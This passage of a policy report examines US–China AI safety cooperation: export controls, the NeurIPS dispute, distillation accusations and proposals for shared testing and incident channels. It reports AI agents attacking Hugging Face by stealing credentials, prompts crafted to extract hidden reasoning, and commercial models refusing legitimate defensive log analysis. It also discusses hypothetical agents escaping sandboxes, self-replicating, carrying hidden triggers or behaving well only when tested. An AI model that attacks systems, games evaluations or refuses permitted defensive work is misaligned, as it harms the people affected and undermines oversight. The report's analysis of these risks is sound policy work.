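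Officials may also change the list. South China Morning Post's *China brings in new export controls on hi-tech products amid US rivalry* reports that the final 2023 version dropped technology for making solar wafers, which had been in the draft. The most useful changes for safety research would be to remove safety performance from the ranking rule and to exempt detectors and vulnerability tools that researchers share for defence.

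## Foreign restrictions and the use of Chinese safety work abroad

A safety method can leave China legally and still go unused abroad. American export rules mostly limit what Americans send to China, so anyone in the United States can read a Chinese safety paper. Working with Chinese researchers can be much harder. Foreign developers may also doubt that a Chinese filter or dataset does only what its makers claim.

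### Chinese developers and institutes on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. American companies need a licence to send them goods, software or technology, and officials will probably refuse it, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). Two of the Chinese names on the list are important for safety research:

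- **Zhipu**, now called Z.ai, develops the GLM models. It joined the list in January 2025 with several related companies, which the Federal Register (2025) names. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) gave the reason as advancing China's military modernisation through AI research.
- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)**, a member of CnAISDA, followed in March 2025, together with a Beijing technology company. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) accuses the two of developing large models and advanced chips for defence, without specifying which of them did what.

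DeepSeek has come close to joining them. An interagency committee approved it for the list in 2025, but as of June 2026 the government had not added it, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The companies added in November 2026 include a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The government added them because they might divert advanced chips, not because of AI research, and Alibaba's Qwen team isn't among them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contains no claim that a diversion took place.

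The committee that runs the list includes the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. It adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department could keep BAAI on the list even if the others wanted to work with it on safety.

### Why joint work is harder than reading papers

The Export Administration Regulations, the rules behind the Entity List, don't apply to information that is already public or to most of the basic research that scientists are free to publish. Americans and BAAI researchers can therefore read each other's published papers.

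A joint project involves much more than finished papers. Suppose a team in Boston and a team at BAAI want to test whether AI agents resist shutdown:

- BAAI can send its benchmark to Boston, because nothing leaves the United States.
- The Boston team can send a published paper or public code.
- It may need a licence to send unpublished software that it intends to keep private.
- It may also need one to explain a company's secret training method on a video call, because passing on technology counts as an export even if nobody ships anything.
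- It would need one to send BAAI an American AI chip.

Universities must decide which rule covers each exchange, and a cautious lawyer may advise against a project even if most of it would be legal. When the US added Zhipu to its Entity List, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted a similar effect on the company's foreign partnerships.

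US visa rules are another obstacle. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they had ties to institutions that supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which links civilian research to the armed forces. Like China's own limits on travel, such rules hinder long research visits more than they hinder the exchange of papers.

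Some governments also keep Chinese AI out of their own systems. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. Under a ban on one company's products, officials can still use Chinese papers and benchmarks, but a broader ban on Chinese models would probably cover guard models such as Qwen3Guard.

### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, announced that it would no longer accept papers from sanctioned institutions because its California-based foundation had to comply with US law. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) tied the ban to a single list, the Specially Designated Nationals list. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, described a ban on researchers at any entity under US sanctions, wider than the conference's earlier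 rule.

The wider reading seems right, because the organisers later said they had meant to cover only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the database they had pointed to also contained dozens of Chinese entities, including large telecoms companies and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

The Chinese response was quick. The China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Chinese professional bodies withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend and called for a boycott. Some researchers outside China also objected. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who refused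 to review papers that year because she thought the policy absurd.

NeurIPS reversed the rule four days after it came to light and apologised, but some Chinese scientists still declined to help oversee the reviews. The ban would have done fairly little harm to frontier safety research, since Megvii and CloudWalk are best known for facial recognition. The boycott could do more harm. For example, a doctoral student at Tsinghua who studies deception in AI models could lose funding to attend, despite having no connection to the sanctioned companies.

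Organisations have overreacted to American rules before. In 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, then let them return once the department had clarified what the rules allowed. Clear official guidance that peer review is permitted would be an easy way to prevent another such case.

### The accusation that six companies copied American models

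On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying from American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The companies allegedly used distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The agencies accept that distillation is a valid technique, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. They say the companies used it to take competitors' abilities, in breach of the terms of use.

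The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that US agencies accuse Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used false accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which could expose reasoning the provider hides.

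American developers had made similar claims earlier in the year, as had the White House in an April memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China denies the accusation. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to "self-reliance" and asked the United States to stop making false accusations. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

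Some large-scale copying probably took place, because the agencies gave a lot of detail that the denial didn't address. The role of the Chinese state is much less certain, since the agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered them. Outsiders also can't check the account records behind the claims.

Copying a model matters for safety because a developer training on its answers can leave out the refusals. The new model may then gain the original's coding skill without learning to refuse requests for malware.

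The countermeasures could also interfere with safety research. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies advised American developers to subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers, as well as to improve detection and intelligence sharing. The agencies also want developers to tell legitimate researchers about the changed answers, but developers first have to recognise those researchers.

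The number of queries won't be enough to distinguish researchers from fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. A researcher who runs a 5,000-question benchmark five times from one account makes 25,000 queries, nearly 40 times that average. Those queries look even more suspicious if the benchmark consists of attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

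A Chinese laboratory comparing Claude with Qwen might then receive altered answers without knowing it, and publish a wrong result about both. Registering trusted evaluators with the developer would solve much of this problem, but registration would be hardest to arrange for Chinese researchers, who are the most likely to come under suspicion.

### Security and the loss of safety knowledge

The security argument for these limits is that American technology can reach the Chinese armed forces. The September advisory claims that copying improves China's military and cyberattack capabilities, and Reuters reported in July that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of American models to train their own. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, criticised the long pause in new listings before November 2026 because he thought it put trade policy ahead of national security.

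BAAI responded that its research is public and that it takes part in international discussions on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Both claims can be true without answering the accusation, since an institute can publish safety research and also build models for defence. The accusation doesn't make BAAI's safety work less useful.

Foreign restrictions seem well justified for chips and unpublished training techniques, which would strengthen a military model as much as a civilian one. They are much harder to justify for a shared definition of an AI incident or a joint test of a published model. The Entity List handles this difference poorly because it lists organisations rather than subjects. The export rules already exempt much of the harmless work, but the exemption helps only if partners are sure enough of it to rely on it.

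An official statement that listed institutes may take part in named kinds of safety testing would therefore help more than removing them from the list and, unlike removal, wouldn't need a unanimous vote. The United States would give up little if the tests used public models and nobody sent chips or unpublished code.

### Use of Chinese models and use of Chinese safety methods

Foreigners use Chinese models on a huge scale, but this is weak evidence that they use Chinese safety methods. Someone who runs Qwen to write software is using whatever safety training Alibaba gave it, but may know nothing about that training and may remove it. The different kinds of use are easy to mix up:

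| Use abroad | Example | What foreigners took from China |
|---|---|---|
| Running a Chinese model for ordinary work | An American start-up writes code with Qwen | A model |
| Studying a Chinese model's safety | Researchers retrain Qwen to see how it goes wrong | A model to experiment on |
| Testing with Chinese data | An American guard model judges answers collected in Beijing | A safety dataset |
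| Building on a Chinese technique | An American university adapts Safe RLHF | A safety method |

**Experiments on Chinese weights** have led to important safety findings abroad. In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws and found that they also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was strong in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which was China's contribution to the original experiment. Qwen's public weights let other researchers repeat and extend the work, and Shanghai AI Laboratory later added a test for the same problem.

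Outsiders have also tested Chinese models for dangerous behaviour. The American and British governments, for example, assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Such tests help anyone who uses the models, but they don't show that the testers learned anything from Chinese safety researchers.

Foreign researchers have also used Chinese safety data and techniques. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, tested its guard model WildGuard on two collections of answers from Peking University, one of them from the Safe RLHF project. Researchers at Tulane University in New Orleans wrote the 2024 paper that applies Safe RLHF's limit on harm to a simpler form of training. Both projects are academic or nonprofit, and both used safety work that Peking University had released in full.

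Citation counts can overstate this kind of influence. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, cited Safe RLHF to show that safety techniques can also improve performance. A citation index would count their paper the same way as Tulane's. Sorting a sample of the citing papers by whether they used the method would give a much better measure.

Download counts have a similar problem. The billion downloads of Qwen models by January 2026 include every chat and coding model in the family, so they don't show how many people run Qwen3Guard. Even a separate count for Qwen3Guard would be an uncertain measure of its users, since one company that downloaded it every hour for a new server would account for 8,760 downloads a year.

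The best evidence that Chinese safety methods are used commercially abroad would be a foreign developer's statement that it had trained or filtered a product with one. But developers keep much of their safety training secret, and an American company has little to gain from advertising a Chinese component after the September accusations. Commercial use could therefore be wider than developers have disclosed. For now, there is stronger evidence that Chinese methods have influenced foreign research than foreign products.

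### How GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after an attack

The most widely reported use of Chinese AI for protection came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events.

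The company wanted AI models to read the log, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the services' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

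Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, drawing on CNBC, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was one of them. It also quotes a Hugging Face manager who credited GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack. Hugging Face's own account, which is safer to rely on, credits the model only with analysis.

The case quickly led to an argument about American safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American developers shouldn't restrict tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders need open models that they can use without asking permission. His business depends on open models, but his practical point is sound, because a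 company under attack can't wait for a provider to review its account.

Hugging Face wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial services. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, wanted developers to give different users different levels of access instead of removing the safeguards. OpenAI did this within days by admitting Hugging Face's team to a programme for trusted users.

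Hugging Face used a Chinese model here but no Chinese safety method. GLM-5.2 was useful because it was capable, ran privately and didn't refuse, all of which an attacker would also value. An outside evaluation had already found it far behind leading American models in safety, so it may have complied partly because its safeguards were weak, rather than because it was better at distinguishing legitimate users from attackers. Hugging Face published no comparison with American open-weight models, one of which might have worked equally well.

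The case also shows how little the Entity List restricts use of Chinese work. Z.ai had been on the list for a year and a half, yet an American company could still download its model and rely on it in an emergency. Hugging Face might have needed a licence to send Z.ai unpublished software.

### Language and censorship

Language is a minor barrier for most academic work, because Chinese researchers publish their main papers in English, but it is a bigger one for knowledge about testing and compliance. CAICT writes its reports in Chinese, and companies that prepare models for official review write their advice for Chinese customers. Foreign readers depend on a few translators, such as CSET and ChinAI, who have to choose what to translate. They are more likely to choose a report on loss of control than a dull manual on checking a chatbot's training data, even if a developer would learn more from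 the manual.

Machine translation helps with reports but less with benchmarks. Chinese internet users often get past filters by replacing a blocked word with one that sounds like it. For example, they write "river crab" (河蟹, *hexie*) for "harmony" (和谐, *hexie*), an official euphemism for censorship. A test question built on such a pun makes no sense in English. The Chinese version would still be useful to a foreign developer with Chinese-speaking users, because English tests would miss these puns.

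Doubts about censorship are harder to deal with. The rules that created a market for Chinese safety tools also require chatbots to avoid politically forbidden answers, so a foreign developer has to ask whether a tool enforces both. The answer depends on what the developer takes:

- **A training technique** such as Safe RLHF has no political content. A developer in Norway can use the mathematics with its own raters.
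- **A public dataset** contains the judgements of the people who labelled it, but the developer can read the examples and delete the ones it disagrees with.
- **A guard model** is harder to inspect. A user can ignore Qwen3Guard's political flags, but that doesn't help if political training has also affected its other categories.
- **A complete model** is the hardest to separate from its political training, because its refusals, opinions and abilities all come from the same weights.

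Political training may have effects outside politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no sensitive terms. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike didn't claim that DeepSeek had intended this. It suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line might have taught it to respond badly to certain words, much as emergent misalignment spreads from code to other subjects.

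That finding concerns a chatbot rather than a safety tool, but a user might want the same test for a guard model. Open weights make the test easy to run. A foreign group could write 500 harmless requests, make a second version of each that mentions Taiwan or Tibet, and compare how often Qwen3Guard flags each version. If the extra flags all fell in the political category, the user could switch that category off and keep the rest. A deliberately hidden trigger would be much harder to find, because the testers would have to guess the words that set it off.

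## What passes through official and expert dialogues

Dialogues between experts and between governments have so far produced mostly joint statements and shared vocabulary, while techniques and test software have spread mainly through publication. The dialogues also create chances to question developers directly, which could help a foreign user who suspects that a Chinese guard model contains a hidden trigger.

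### Expert dialogues

**The International Dialogues on AI Safety** are in-person meetings of senior scientists from China and the West, who have included Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, and misleading their makers about any of this. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that a model is safe before deploying it.

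Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own framework with red lines that same month, and its tests cover self-replication and deception. The vocabulary may have come from the scientists' statements, although "red line" is also a common phrase in Chinese policy. The statements contain no code, test questions or results. The scientists sign as individuals, so neither their employers nor their governments have to act on the statements.

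The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference that included researchers from Chinese and American institutions. It sorts safety research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. It also identifies work that competitors would gain from sharing. Funders in Beijing and London can use it to see where their projects overlap, which makes it closer to a method than a list of red lines is. But it is a research agenda, so it identifies problems without solving them.

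**The International AI Safety Report 2026** is the latest edition of the scientific review that Bengio leads, and Chinese experts took part in it. It gives officials in many countries the same account of the evidence. Because it reviews existing research, it can generally bring a Chinese method to more readers only after the method is public, and would be unlikely to include, for example, an unpublished test by Alibaba.

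### CnAISDA, the United Nations and WAICO

CnAISDA, the network that represents Chinese safety institutions abroad, has mostly provided introductions and a place on the programme at international events. It has few test methods of its own to share because its members do the testing. Nine countries and the European Union set up an international network of safety institutes in November 2024 without China. Members of that network have run joint tests, which help them find out why two teams get different results from the same model. CnAISDA has no routine exchange of this kind with them.

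The best example of a method passing between a foreign safety institute and a Chinese laboratory is Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which Shanghai AI Laboratory used in 2025. The laboratory didn't need a dialogue to get the software, because the British institute had put the code online.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026. Because it is open to every member state, it is useful for stating national positions but poorly suited to working through a test protocol. China still prefers the UN to a two-country arrangement. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls for the UN to be the "main channel", while promising to keep talking to Washington. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Donald Trump as opposing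 "any form of globalist regulation", so a UN safety standard would probably lack American support for now.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, has 29 founding signatories. It focuses on capacity building, which means helping countries train people and use AI. China's offers of training places and a weather-warning system fit that purpose. A ministry without its own AI laboratory might learn through WAICO how to run a Chinese benchmark or install a guard model. China is much less likely to share unpublished research on deception through WAICO, since few recipients could use it and WAICO's purpose doesn't require it.

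### The US–China talks

Chinese and American officials have also discussed AI risks directly, holding one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little further cooperation followed until 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Result on AI |
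|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
| 20 September | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng in New York | First exchange; American proposal for incident notices |
| 23–25 September | Trump and Xi in Washington | Agreement on an incident channel and a further round in November |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Spoken understanding on military AI |
| 27 November | Planned second round | Unclear whether it took place |

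US Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side, and Vice-Premier He leads the Chinese side. In May, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had added few details by July. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco that month, Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, argued for talks anyway, saying they let the United States see where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable.

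The mood before the September meetings was poor. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI while also wanting to slow China down. The Chinese foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering. American agencies had just accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. The two governments still met, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a standard diplomatic phrase that reveals nothing about their technical content.

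The United States and China use different names for their AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses the American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a more careful Chinese statement that Beijing "respects the US side's wording". China still calls it an AI dialogue. The difference is harmless in a title, but an incident notice could cause real trouble if the two sides used different words for the same thing or meant different things by the same word.

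In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. This was the closest either government had come to addressing safety methods, though neither had announced which tests it would discuss.

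Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent afterwards gave two versions of what they had agreed on military AI, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would let armies automate many smaller decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

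The November round was due a week later, on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News, which said that officials were preparing the agenda online and in person. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as scheduled. It isn't yet clear whether it took place or produced anything. If it was postponed, the leaders will have another chance to discuss it in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects them to meet.

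### What the incident channel would carry

The September agreement treats the incident channel separately from the dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions the channel alongside a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House's announcement gave no starting date and didn't define which incidents would justify a call or what information the two sides would share.

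VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several analysts' views on how the channel could work. Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She would want both leaders told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

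A government can't warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of, so Triolo puts domestic reporting first, followed by an agreed threshold and technical staff to run the channel. China has a head start on domestic reporting because it already requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents.

If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and reached a hospital network in Chengdu, a useful first notice would include when the agent got in, which systems it reached, whether it was still active, and a statement that no American agency had sent it. The Chinese side could then isolate the network and would have less reason to treat the intrusion as an attack. The developer wouldn't have to hand over the model or explain how it was trained. The notice could also leave out the exact software flaw until the affected companies had fixed it, unless the hospital needed that detail to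 stop the agent.

The United States first proposed the notices in New York. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that an alert system needs only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He suggests named contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures.

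Past hotlines are a reason for doubt. Lim and Kok note that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the AI channel is feasible but wonders whether officials will use it well. He adds that the plan leaves out the private sector. This seems the more serious problem, because a developer will usually know about an escaped agent before its government does.

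In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan proposes "selective sharing", in which officials begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, including cases that are already public. The two sides could practise on the July attack on Hugging Face without revealing anything new, and learn whether they would have classified it the same way.

### Four proposals for sharing methods

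The channel would carry news of failures. Other proposals would bring the two countries' testing methods closer together:

- **A common incident vocabulary** would give both sides the same words for the same events. Nuclear regulators already use a seven-level scale that runs from a minor anomaly to a major accident. An AI scale might place an agent that probes its sandbox on a low level and one that damages an outside system much higher.
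- **A common test suite** would let institutes in both countries run the same tasks. To stay out of training data, part of the suite would have to be private, and its owners would have to replace that part regularly.
- **Mutual recognition of evaluations** , the idea that Zhou Bowen raised in March 2026, would let each side accept results from the other's tests.
- **An international standard for safety evaluation** would set out what a proper test involves, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

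The nuclear agency in this comparison does two different jobs. It writes safety standards, which are largely advisory, and sends experts to review a power station when a country asks. It also inspects nuclear material under binding agreements to check that nobody has diverted it. The advisory work would be fairly easy to copy for AI, but inspection would be much harder. Inspectors can measure uranium, but they have no equally simple way to measure what a company has trained a model to do.

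James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control isn't a suitable framework at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. He favours standards, principles and guidelines instead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, handling models that recognise when they are being tested, and building sandboxes that models can't escape. Progress on any of these would help both countries, even without a treaty.

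In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin commentary, Abiri (2026) argues that the US-China dialogue on AI should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would suit the proposals on testing, because if both governments required a test for self-replication before release, each would have a reason to ask how well the other's test worked.

### How two institutes could accept each other's tests

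If an institute in Shanghai and one in London both tested whether an AI agent can copy itself to another machine, they would need to take roughly five steps.

1. They agree on what counts as success. For example, the agent must move its own weights to a second computer and start a working copy there.
2. They exchange the conditions of the test, including the agent's permissions, tools, time limit and number of attempts. They also say how hard they tried to get the best performance from the model, since a lazy tester will find few dangerous abilities.
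3. Both test the same open-weight model and compare results.
4. Each shows the other a small sample of its private tasks, so that the partner can judge their quality.
5. Each report identifies the exact version of the model, and the partner may repeat some of the tests.

The third step needs some statistics. Suppose the agent copies itself in 12 of 200 attempts in Shanghai and 18 of 200 in London, or 6% and 9%. If the true rate is the same in both places, the best estimate of it is 7.5%, and the standard error of the difference is

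$$\sqrt{0.075 \times 0.925 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is only slightly larger, so chance could easily explain it. If London had counted 36 successes, or 18%, the gap would be nearly four standard errors. The institutes would then have to look for a difference in their set-ups, such as a tool that only London's agent had.

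An agent that never succeeds in 200 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A certificate marked only "passed" would leave out this uncertainty.

The institutes could keep a good deal to themselves:

| Part of the test | What they exchange | What they can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Topics, scoring rules and a few samples | Most of the tasks and their solutions |
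| Test environment | Tools, permissions and known weaknesses | The institute's own network and security |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Weights of closed models, training data and code |
| Results | Success rates, number of attempts and failed runs | Attack prompts that still work |

Two institutes testing the same agent might both get a reassuring result because it recognised the tests and behaved well. They should also exchange evidence of how often the agent's reasoning mentions being tested, and try versions of the tests that look more like ordinary work. Even these steps won't catch a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

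Mutual recognition would also help with unequal access, since Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models in China. If Shanghai accepted London's test of a closed American model, it would learn something about the model without having access to it. In return, London could rely on Shanghai for tasks in Chinese, which few foreign testers can write well.

Two governments can accept the same result and still set different limits. Both institutes could agree that a model copies itself in 6% of attempts, and one government could allow its release while the other refused. This makes recognition easier to negotiate, because neither side has to give up control over its own market.

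### Whether cooperation needs trust

Liu Chong of CICIR, a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, argues that rivals can cooperate on AI safety without sharing model parameters or core technology. The example of the two institutes supports his argument, since those in London and Shanghai could compare tests without exchanging the weights of any closed model. Incident notices don't require sharing weights either. Liu's affiliation makes his argument somewhat more credible, because the security services would be among the first to object if they thought such exchanges exposed Chinese secrets.

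The principle still rules out some valuable work. To find a hidden trigger, researchers may need to examine a model's internal signals, which they can't do through an API. "Core technology" is also a flexible term, and in China's draft export rules it may cover safety training. If officials read Liu's limit that broadly, participants in the dialogue could compare test results but not the training methods that improve them.

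David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objects instead that the United States can't verify Chinese commitments. He is right about some of the most important ones. No outsider can currently confirm that a country hasn't trained a dangerous model in secret, and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no announced means of monitoring. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about American promises.

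The objection is much weaker for shared tests. If a Chinese institute reports how an open-weight model behaves, a foreign one can download the model and check. It doesn't have to repeat every test. Suppose one in ten of an institute's reported scores is false, and its partner repeats 20 of them at random. If the partner can recognise a false score when it sees one, its chance of catching at least one is

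$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

or 88%. An institute that wanted others to keep accepting its certificates would be foolish to take that risk. The check fails for a closed model that the partner can't run, and a developer could also give the testers a safer version than the one it sells. For such models, verification would require supervised access, which neither country has offered the other.

Some benefits of dialogue don't depend on verification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations allow, told a panel that dialogue can still help both governments understand the risks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University (no relation to the former adviser) argues that the leaders don't need a formal agreement, because acknowledging that AI endangers both countries gives officials and researchers political room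 to meet.

A false incident notice would be harder to catch than a false test score, at least at first. But the country receiving it could check it against its own network logs, and a government that lied about one attack would make its next warning much less useful. The greater danger is probably that incidents will go unreported. Neither government can pass on an incident that a company has kept to itself, so the channel will depend on domestic reporting rules as much as on trust between Washington and Beijing.
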